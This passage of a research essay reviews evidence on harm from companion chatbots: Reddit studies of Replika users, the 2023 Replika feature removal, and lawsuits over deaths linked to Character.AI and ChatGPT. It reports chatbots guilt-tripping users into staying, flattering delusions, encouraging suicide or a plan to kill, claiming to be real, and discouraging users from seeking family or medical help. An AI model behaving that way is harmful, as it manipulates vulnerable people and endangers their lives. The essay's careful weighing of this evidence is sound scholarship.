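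Romance became a large part of the product, whatever Luka first intended. An earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, cited in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with it. A subscription business needs customers who are too attached to the companion to cancel, even if their conversations are short.

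### Users who looked after their chatbot

Laestadius and colleagues searched Replika's main Reddit forum in April 2021 for posts containing words such as "lonely", "depression" and "therapist". After removing irrelevant results, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Starting without a hypothesis, they labelled what each post described, met weekly to settle disagreements, and grouped the labels into broader categories.

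Many of the users had been lonely, anxious or depressed before they installed the app. Several wrote that Replika had helped them when they were suicidal, and one called it a "lifeline". They mostly credited its companionship, and few mentioned the mental-health exercises.

Users also described a chatbot that seemed to need them. One felt guilty for neglecting a Replika and pictured her waiting by her phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. When a third announced a plan to delete the app, the Replika "began to cry". That user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, because users weighed the chatbot's apparent needs when deciding what to do, sometimes putting those needs above their own distress. They argue that this makes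 dependence on Replika different from overuse of social media, where users do not usually worry about the app's needs.

Users could feel this guilt without believing that the chatbot was alive. Some did forget that Replika was not human or seriously ask whether it was sentient, but one wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other. Interviewees in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were also deeply attached to Replika or ChatGPT while denying that it had "real" human qualities. These accounts are good support for claim 7, that people will rely on chatbots for friendship and some will be harmed even though they know what they are talking to.

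These posts also fill one of the gaps in the evidence on manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires knowing why a person complied, and in these posts people say they kept talking out of guilt. Whether anything in Replika's training or scripts rewarded the pleading remains unknown. Luka may have written it in, or the model may have learned it from human conversations. Later research on farewells, described in the Harvard Gazette, found such pressure in several companion apps.

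Other posts describe replies that failed people in a crisis. One Replika called a distressed user boring. Users shared screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These posts connect bad advice to suicidal users (claim 9) with attachment, which the DeepMind catalogue had not done. One user, close to self-harm, wrote that they "needed" Replika to help because they had no "real people" to talk to, and that its replies were making things worse. That dependence would have made the app harder to close than it was for someone merely testing it.

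Of the posts, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones; some described both. This ratio is weak evidence about Replika's users in general, because the search terms selected people who were writing about mental health, and someone who got bored with the app after a week would probably never have joined the forum. Most posts describe a single point in time, so they cannot show whether someone's condition got better or worse. Users generally said they had been lonely before Replika, not because of it, which counts against the simplest form of Turkle's warning about displacement (claim 4), though people are not always good judges of why they are lonely.

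### Teenagers' posts and donated conversations

A much larger collection has the same problem. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keywords to find posts about attachment and overuse, then had a language model pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of those the model labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. Nobody verified any author's age. The final set contains 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

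The researchers sorted the material into seven overlapping themes. The largest, with 1,730 posts, covers reliance that had caused problems such as guilt, stigma or neglected schoolwork. Support that was always available appears in 1,553 posts, and emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and wellbeing in 844. Both the keyword search and the instructions for extracting quotations were designed to find dependence, so the largest theme's 44 per cent share of posts (1,730 of 3,930) is not an estimate of how many teenage users have such problems.

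The individual accounts are more informative than the totals. One writer had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real" (the researchers lightly reworded the quotations to protect the writers). A third found that real people now struggled to meet the expectations the chatbot had set, which is almost exactly what Turkle feared. But a fourth had rehearsed romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Chatbots can therefore displace human relationships or help people practise for them, and forum posts cannot show which is more common.

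Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read users' conversations instead of relying on their memories. Of 303 adult Character.AI and Replika users who answered a survey, 167 agreed to donate their chats. After excluding fragments and pure role-play, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 people aged 18 to 76. Three to five people coded each conversation for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for signs of harm arising from the relationship with the chatbot.

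At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2 per cent), but signs of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5 per cent). The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it includes mild behaviour. The most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, included asking it for stories about its life as a spy. The behaviours also occurred in fewer than a tenth of users' messages, and five conversations accounted for 60.7 per cent of the messages that contained them. A few people relied heavily on their chatbots, while most of the others showed occasional signs of reliance.

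"Harm" also covers a wide range here. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and when it replied by asking his name, he said he felt it was not listening. This was a brief disappointment with a poor product. Another user wrote of feeling sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. That conversation may have revealed loneliness more than caused it. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that overreliance and the harms sometimes occurred together, not that overreliance caused them. Their transcripts also cover only the chats, so they could have missed damage to a user's marriage or job unless the user mentioned it.

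### The change of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of any real age check. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for users everywhere, without warning. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* links the removal to the Italian ban. Users who tried to continue an intimate conversation got scripted refusals that sounded corporate and sometimes legalistic.

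Users on Reddit reacted so intensely that moderators posted mental-health resources. Users called their chatbots "lobotomized". One, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, promised to "try my best to teach" a Replika to be affectionate again. Another compared Luka to a phone company that interferes with a long-distance couple. In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February.

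The episode is useful evidence because it resembles an experiment. The change was sudden, happened on a known date, and was not chosen by the community's members, so differences between the same community's posts before and after it are probably related to the change.

Researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used language software to classify their tone. Before 3 February, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards there were 60 positive and 141 negative. Much of that increase came from people writing more, since the total number of posts per day rose about fourfold. The share of negative posts, which is a better measure, rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by about one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about four around another Replika update in June 2023. The negative share stayed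 above its earlier level for nearly a month.

It is less certain that this was grief. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically significant, and customers who lose something they paid for are angry too. The same research team therefore asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate their reactions out of 100. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app or car. But their average rating for mourning Replika was 64, higher than for any other product and lower only than for a pet, at 75. This suggests that attached users expect to feel something other than a customer's annoyance. However, the team recruited these people through Replika's official forums, with the help of its chief executive, and nearly half regarded their Replika as a partner.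 Their ratings were also predictions of how they would feel.

The comparison with an experiment is also limited because Luka changed the app for everyone at once, so no group of users kept the old version. The Italian order and the press coverage came at the same time, and angry posts attract more angry posts. The 3,784 people who wrote on Reddit also do not represent all users of an app that had been downloaded about 20 million times by then.

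Distress at losing a companion does not show that having it was harmful. People also grieve for pets that did them no harm. The episode is strong evidence that users were attached to their companions, and that such attachment gives a company power over its customers. But a count of negative posts cannot establish emotional dependence, because it does not show whether the reliance was harming anyone.

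The Garante finished its case in 2025 and fined Luka 5 million euros. It found that in February 2023 the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data, gave them inadequate information about it, and had no age verification although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. The authority could establish these breaches of data protection law without showing that Replika had made anyone dependent. But the breaches bear on the ethics critics' complaint about companies, because Luka was inviting people to confide in a product it advertised as caring, with no working check on whether they were children.

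### GPT-4o and other withdrawals

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users objected. One user in the collection by Namvarpour and colleagues describes the update as an unwanted breakup. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, but later announced that it would retire the model.

Unlike Luka, OpenAI was selling a general-purpose chatbot. It had not removed a romantic feature, and presumably saw the change as an upgrade. The reaction therefore shows that people can form this kind of attachment outside companion apps too. It is unclear how widespread the attachment was, because *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) says only that some of the many complaints involved mourning. Others presumably came from people whose work had been disrupted.

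Users who missed GPT-4o may also have missed its flattery. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn one update to the model because, by the company's account, it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Posts mourning the model might look much the same whether the user had lost a good listener or one that agreed with everything.

Other companies' decisions have produced similar reactions. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes forums filled with panicked posts from young users when Character.AI restricted access for under-18s. They wrote of "losing the only 'person' who listens". Character.AI had introduced the restriction as a safety measure after a lawsuit over a boy's death. Changing a product to protect future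 users may hurt those who already depend on it, which is a reason to warn them and phase changes in.

An MIT Media Lab study of five online communities may explain why reactions vary so much. According to the summary in *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many users distinguished the companion from the company that hosted it. Someone who makes this distinction can believe that the companion still exists and that the company is using the new restrictions to hold it back.

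Laestadius and colleagues had already seen users separate the chatbot from the company after the paywall of late 2020, when users described Luka as victimising both them and their Replikas. Their response counts against one prediction in the DeepMind catalogue, that people would blame a human-like chatbot for what it did and overlook the company behind it. When a companion changed, attached users often defended the chatbot and blamed the company.

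### Users who say it helped

The most important evidence of benefit is a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). The students were lonelier than is typical for their age. Three per cent, about 30 people, said Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

Three per cent is small, but the outcome is grave enough to matter even if most of the 30 were mistaken. If only five of them were right, five people are alive because of an app that also made others feel guilty. A similar share of Replika's millions of users would be a very large number of people, but the survey of students doesn't justify extending the figure to other users.

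The survey can't show how many of the 30 were right. It had no comparison group, and a person who got through a terrible night while talking to Replika can't know what would have happened without it. They might have called a friend, or the impulse might have passed. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had died, and people the app had upset were less likely to still be using it. These gaps probably make Replika look better than it is, while a search for posts about depression makes it look worse.

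Anyone who believes users who say Replika harmed them, but not those who say it saved them, needs a reason for the difference. The two groups can overlap. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study told a chatbot that it had helped keep them alive, but also felt guilty for not spending enough time with it and at another point complained that it no longer seemed to care whether they came back. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes the wider research as conflicting, with some studies finding less isolation among users and others finding dependence and withdrawal from people. Self-reports are unlikely to resolve the conflict, because users cannot observe how they would have fared without the chatbot.

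### Who foresaw the grief

Users' accounts also show that many people treated chatbots as friends and that Replika talked freely about its feelings, as Kokotajlo had predicted (claim 14). They don't show that users' reactions had trained it to do so, which was also part of the prediction. Teenagers' reports of giving up sleep and schoolwork fit the warning about excessive use (claim 8), but nobody outside the companies knows which metrics the chatbots were tuned to improve. The accounts can't be used to test Barnes's forecast that about half of people would bond with a tailored companion (claim 16), because people who felt no bond had little reason to post.

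None of the 17 claims predicted that users would grieve when a company changed its product. Barnes came fairly close in 2021 with her remarks on lock-in and on Replika users' guilt, but neither she nor Kokotajlo described a person mourning a companion after a software update.

Researchers who studied Replika's users did foresee the distress of losing a companion. Marita Skjuve and colleagues reported in 2021 that attached users already worried about the grief they would feel if they lost access. In early 2022 Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina suggested that interrupted access might cause distress. Laestadius and colleagues published their findings in December 2022, about six weeks before Replika removed erotic role-play. They described users who had cried themselves to sleep or mentioned suicide after the 2020 paywall, and warned that a privately owned companion exists at its owner's discretion.

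Knox and colleagues list older precedents. Ted Chiang published a story in 2010 about people struggling to keep their digital creatures running after the platform closed. In 2013 players protested when Electronic Arts shut down the game Pet Society, and some Japanese owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO held mourning ceremonies after the company stopped repairing it. The same reaction to losing a chatbot would have been easy to predict in 2021. But withdrawing a feature or replacing a model is an ordinary business decision, and neither the ethics critics nor the safety researchers were looking for harm in such decisions.

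## Press reports and court records of deaths and violence

Replika users on Reddit could explain what the chatbot had meant to them. After a death, others must infer the chatbot's role from the messages left behind, and most of them have a stake in the answer. A chat log may reach the public through a newspaper, a lawsuit or a judge. How far to trust it depends on who chose the excerpts and whether anyone could contest them.

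### How much each kind of record establishes

Newspaper reports are the weakest evidence. A reporter may have read the chat log and spoken to the family, but nobody has questioned the family under oath. A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, is not much stronger, because lawyers write it to persuade and fill it with claims they hope to prove later. The same is true of the company's answer. Log excerpts in a complaint are more reliable than the argument around them, since the company has its own copy of the log and can expose a false quotation, though a misleading selection is harder to expose.

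Many of the rulings that make headlines do not establish any facts. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow a claim. If so, the case continues. A dismissal can also leave the facts undecided. If a court held that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, a family could lose even if the output had caused the death. A settlement does not establish cause either, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial.

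Findings made after a hearing of evidence carry the most weight, but they cover only the question before the court or official. A medical examiner determines how a person died, and a criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty. An inquest or a civil trial could examine the chatbot's role directly. In 2022, for example, a London coroner found that social media content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. As of the start of December 2026, none of the civil cases below appears to have produced a comparable finding about a chatbot.

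### The Belgian man and Jaswant Singh Chail

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to a chatbot called Eliza on Chai, an app that offers a choice of AI characters. His widow, who shared the logs with journalists, said his anxiety about climate change had become extreme. In the published excerpts, he raises the idea of giving up his life so that AI can save the planet. The replies encourage the idea and include a promise that he and Eliza will live together in paradise.

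Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was adding "helpful text" beneath unsafe topics. Another co-founder told Vice that Chai itself had tuned the model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. That statement is unusually direct evidence of what a company wanted from its chatbot, but it does not show that the tuning produced these replies. The rest of the case comes from a newspaper report that withheld the man's name, so other reporters could check little of it. No court has tested his widow's belief that he would have lived without the chatbot.

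The record is much stronger in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, because a British judge heard psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

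The court heard that Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai, and considered himself in a relationship with it. When he wrote that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this very wise. He told psychiatrists he had thought that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death. The judge accepted that he had lost touch with reality and become psychotic.

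However, Chail did not get the idea from Replika. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and before he installed the app that December, he had applied for jobs that might bring him near the royal family. In the logs, Replika agreed with him at every important point, and its replies could have strengthened his resolve. But the judge was sentencing Chail and did not have to decide whether Replika was responsible. Luka was not a party and had no occasion to argue its side.

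### Sewell Setzer and the later claims against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that he had become intensely attached to the character and withdrawn from other people. In their last exchange, the chatbot wrote, "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

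That line does not mention death, and a program playing a distant lover could produce it even if it had not detected what Setzer meant by coming home. It reads as an invitation to die to someone who knows what happened next. Kevin Roose, to whom Sydney had declared its love, reported in the New York Times that the same character had earlier told Setzer not to hurt himself. Garcia's lawyers quote a different exchange, in which the character seems to dismiss his doubts about killing himself. Roose also reported that Setzer knew he was talking to a program, and that a notice above every chat reminded users that the characters' words were made up.

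Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to accept this argument at that stage, and let most of the case proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether she also decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence side, treats the chatbot's status as still open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the ruling as having treated it as a product. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before any court had evaluated the chat logs.

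Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in the same month, over child safety in general rather than a particular death. Many of the allegations were redacted from the public complaint until he filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a Reuters report, the filing quotes chats from 2025 in which characters insult a user's appearance and encourage self-injury and starvation. It is unclear who held these conversations or why, and an investigator posing as a troubled teenager could have obtained the same text without coming to any harm.

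The filing also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had urged them to kill themselves. If genuine, the email shows that someone had alerted the company to the problem, which the quoted chats alone cannot show. The company has said that it prioritises users' safety, and Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, which may make a full trial less likely. On 14 October a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and for users' private conversations in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company's restrictions on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

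### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August and published parts of his chat log. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help write a note, and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They also allege that it presented itself as the one listener who really understood him.

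The Raines blame decisions at OpenAI for this. They allege that the company told the model to assume users had good intentions, cut short its safety testing, and did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It also said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had looked for information on a suicide forum and another AI service. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's legal position that the harm was at least partly due to Adam's "misuse" of the product.

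The family disputes the charge of misuse, saying that ChatGPT itself had suggested it could discuss the subject for fiction. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot as it was programmed to work. OpenAI had also conceded that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. If the product encourages long conversations and becomes less safe during them, it is hard to call months of confiding in it "misuse".

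OpenAI counts a hundred referrals in the chat log, while the Raines' lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. But every referral to a suicide helpline presumably adds to both totals. Readers need to know what came before and after each referral, especially whether ChatGPT then supplied what Adam had asked for. No court has decided this yet.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

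On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Those rulings don't cover why Soelberg killed her.

Much of the evidence about ChatGPT comes from videos Soelberg posted online of his chats with it. He believed that people were plotting against him, and ChatGPT repeatedly supported this belief. In one reply, it agreed that new packaging on a bottle was consistent with a secret attempt to kill him. In others, it linked symbols on a restaurant receipt to his mother and a demon, and put his risk of delusion "near zero". He called the chatbot Bobby, considered it his best friend, and expected to meet it again in the afterlife.

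The deaths led to two lawsuits. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoia and helped direct it at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court later that month. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to drop the federal case in favour of the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying in this procedural ruling that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same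 question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could therefore find that the model caused one death but not the other.

Soelberg's videos may not be representative, because he chose what to post, and someone convinced of a conspiracy would naturally post the replies that confirmed it. Adams's estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how often ChatGPT challenged him or told him to see a doctor.

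### The lawsuits of 2026

The Raine and Adams suits are now part of a much larger group. In early 2026 a California judge coordinated the cases against OpenAI in the state's courts under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, though other reports give 12. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the motion that led to the order. The motion describes eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Coordination lets one judge manage the questions the cases share, and does not indicate who is right.

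By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that day that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products.

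Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his family sued in October. They say he had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, they allege, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without prompting, and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. When he asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. On the day he died, they say, it complied with his request to schedule posts for after his death.

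Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both words would be expected in any conversation about ancient ethics. It would be more useful to know whether Mathias or the chatbot first connected philosophy with wanting to die.

Tech Justice Law (2026), the group representing the family, announced the suit together with two other suits whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), which repeats the plaintiffs' side, reports that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the police did reach that conclusion, it is official evidence against some other explanations. But it would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, and suicidal teenagers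 often hide their distress.

On 14 October 2026, the day the Habibs sued, eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety. The states also present the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. These suits add to the number of accusers, but large passages in the eight complaints are identical, so they are not eight independent investigations.

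The largest case about violence concerns a different issue, whether OpenAI should have warned the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Plaintiffs allege that staff had recommended contacting the police and that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls the claims about public relations untrue in WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

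By November, OpenAI had asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), it argued that ChatGPT's conversations were protected speech and that it had no duty to warn because neither it nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist. That month it also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the company's argument that established law did not recognise such claims. The ethics and safety warnings were about what chatbots do to their users, so the failure to call the police does not test them, though a company that knew of a danger and kept quiet may be at fault.

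### What the chatbots allegedly did

The cases involve four alleged mechanisms, usually in combination: the user believed the chatbot was a person or at least conscious, became attached to it, received encouragement or agreement from it, or did not get a proper referral to help.

| Case | Highest-ranking record | Belief in a person or conscious being | Attachment | Encouragement or agreement | Failure to refer to help |
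|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Press report | Unclear | Reported | Reported | Chai promised help text afterwards |
| Chail, Replika | Criminal sentence | Yes, an angel | Yes, romantic | Yes, in logs before the court | Not reported |
| Setzer, Character.AI | Complaint, then settlement | No, according to Roose | Alleged, romantic | Alleged, though one reply discouraged him | Alleged |
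| Raine, ChatGPT | Complaint and answer | Not central | Alleged | Alleged | Disputed; OpenAI cites over 100 referrals |
| Soelberg, ChatGPT | Complaints and his own videos | Alleged, a being with a soul | Yes, "best friend" | Yes, in his videos | Alleged |
| Habib, ChatGPT | Complaint | Not central | Alleged, as a mentor | Alleged | Alleged |

Fewer users in these cases believed the chatbot was a person or a conscious being than the warnings about mind attribution would suggest. The clearest example of such a belief is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with episodes of confusion, who died after a fall in March 2025 on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a woman. It had repeatedly told him it was real. Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide that October, believed he was rescuing a sentient AI wife, according to his father's suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot. But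 Setzer apparently knew he was talking to a chatbot, and neither the Raines nor the Habibs base their case on their son having mistaken ChatGPT for a human.

This pattern fits claim 7, that people will rely on chatbots for therapy or friendship and some will come to harm even though they know what chatbots are. Raine's case also closely matches claim 9, because his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him both bad advice and accurate information when he needed help. As in the Replika posts, attachment adds to the danger, since a boy who believes that only ChatGPT understands him has more reason to act on what it tells him.

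The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, may be an example of what Weizenbaum feared, that people would put a computer's judgment above human judgment (claim 3). She died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that she was following a plan that ChatGPT had drawn up and no doctor had approved. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, but notes that this does not establish OpenAI's responsibility. Her parents also say that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctor, which, if true, means it steered her away from medical judgment.

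The chatbots' encouragement and agreement fit the safety warnings better. Barnes predicted, with politics in mind, that customer feedback would train chatbots to tell people what they wanted to hear (claim 15). Soelberg's videos show ChatGPT agreeing with his paranoid suspicions, and Chail's logs show Replika encouraging his plan to kill. Neither case shows that training on feedback caused these replies. Replika in 2021 was also a much weaker system than ChatGPT in 2025, so similar replies may have had different causes.

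Claim 10 is that models will manipulate people because doing so improves a score. The eight states and several families allege this of OpenAI's models, but they say the company intended it, whereas Kenton and colleagues described an accident. Determining which explanation is right would require evidence of what OpenAI rewarded in training and what its staff knew about the effects. Lawsuits may eventually supply this evidence, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents that researchers cannot get. Nothing published from these cases so far suggests that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

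The first three cases in the table involve companion apps and the last three involve ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT probably appears partly because it has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. Lawyers also have more reason to sue a rich company than a small one. But the way these users came to rely on ChatGPT resembles Barnes's "assistant bot" (claim 17), in that they first trusted it with everyday matters. Raine and Habib both started with schoolwork. A safety rule that applied only to companion apps would not have covered ChatGPT.

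### The dispute over cause

OpenAI's claims about prior illness, other causes and misleading excerpts bear on whether the warnings were right, because they concern what happened. Its arguments about free speech, products and the duty to warn concern only what the law allows.

The most obvious objection to blaming the chatbots is that these users were already ill. Chail was psychotic, Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years, and police reports on Soelberg from 2018 onwards describe alcoholism and suicide attempts. People in that condition might have died, or killed, without a chatbot. The plaintiffs reply that illness made the chatbot's agreement dangerous. Even Soelberg's estate concedes that he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. A company with hundreds of millions of users must expect some of them to be ill, and a victim's unusual fragility generally doesn't excuse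 a defendant from legal liability.

The reply is stronger on liability than on cause. Vulnerable people are more likely to be harmed by a bad answer, but they are also more likely to come to harm without one, and we cannot tell from a single case which happened. This also makes the cases weaker evidence on claim 2, that a program can produce delusions in people with no prior illness. Habib is the only user in the table whose lawyers stress that he was healthy. Psychiatrists' case reports are a better source of evidence on this claim.

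Other causes raise the same difficulty. Before his death, Raine had lost his place on the basketball team and moved to online schooling because of illness. According to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people and they had ignored him. His parents respond that ChatGPT was actively discouraging him from confiding in them. If the chat log supports this, the chatbot partly caused the absence of help from his family, which then cannot count as a separate cause. The order of the messages could largely settle this by showing whether he withdrew from his family before or after ChatGPT began to discourage him.

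James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates may still win, because a civil case requires less proof than a criminal one, but he has to show that there was a plot before he can show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

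Lawyers for a family quote the worst few lines from thousands, and OpenAI has objected that the Raines' complaint used selected passages that needed more context. The families can reply that a few terrible answers may be enough, even if the rest were harmless. That is fair if the question is whether the product failed. It is less helpful for judging whether the failure changed what the person did, because the ordinary messages around it may show that the person had already decided, or was wavering until the reply came.

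Companies have also been selective with chat logs, a problem that could be remedied by letting independent experts read the complete logs. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI used the full log to argue that Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three a day from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also asked the court to keep the log sealed, arguing that publishing it might harm the police investigation. British Columbia's government and the school district objected that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, a total that may include ChatGPT's replies, and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due on 17 December 2026 to hear a request from the publisher of the Wall Street Journal to unseal the records.

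## Clinical reports of delusions linked to chatbots

Some plaintiffs allege that a chatbot made them psychotic, and their lawyers choose which evidence to present. Psychiatrists can examine the patient, ask relatives when the symptoms began, check for drugs and physical illness, and follow the patient after treatment. Since late 2025, they have published a small number of case reports on delusions linked to chatbots, a few of them based on long chat logs.

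### Whether Weizenbaum meant illness

Weizenbaum's "delusional thinking" would have to meet a strict definition to count as delusion in the clinical sense. The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Delusion*, requires a false belief that the person holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes, and that their culture or religion does not ordinarily accept.

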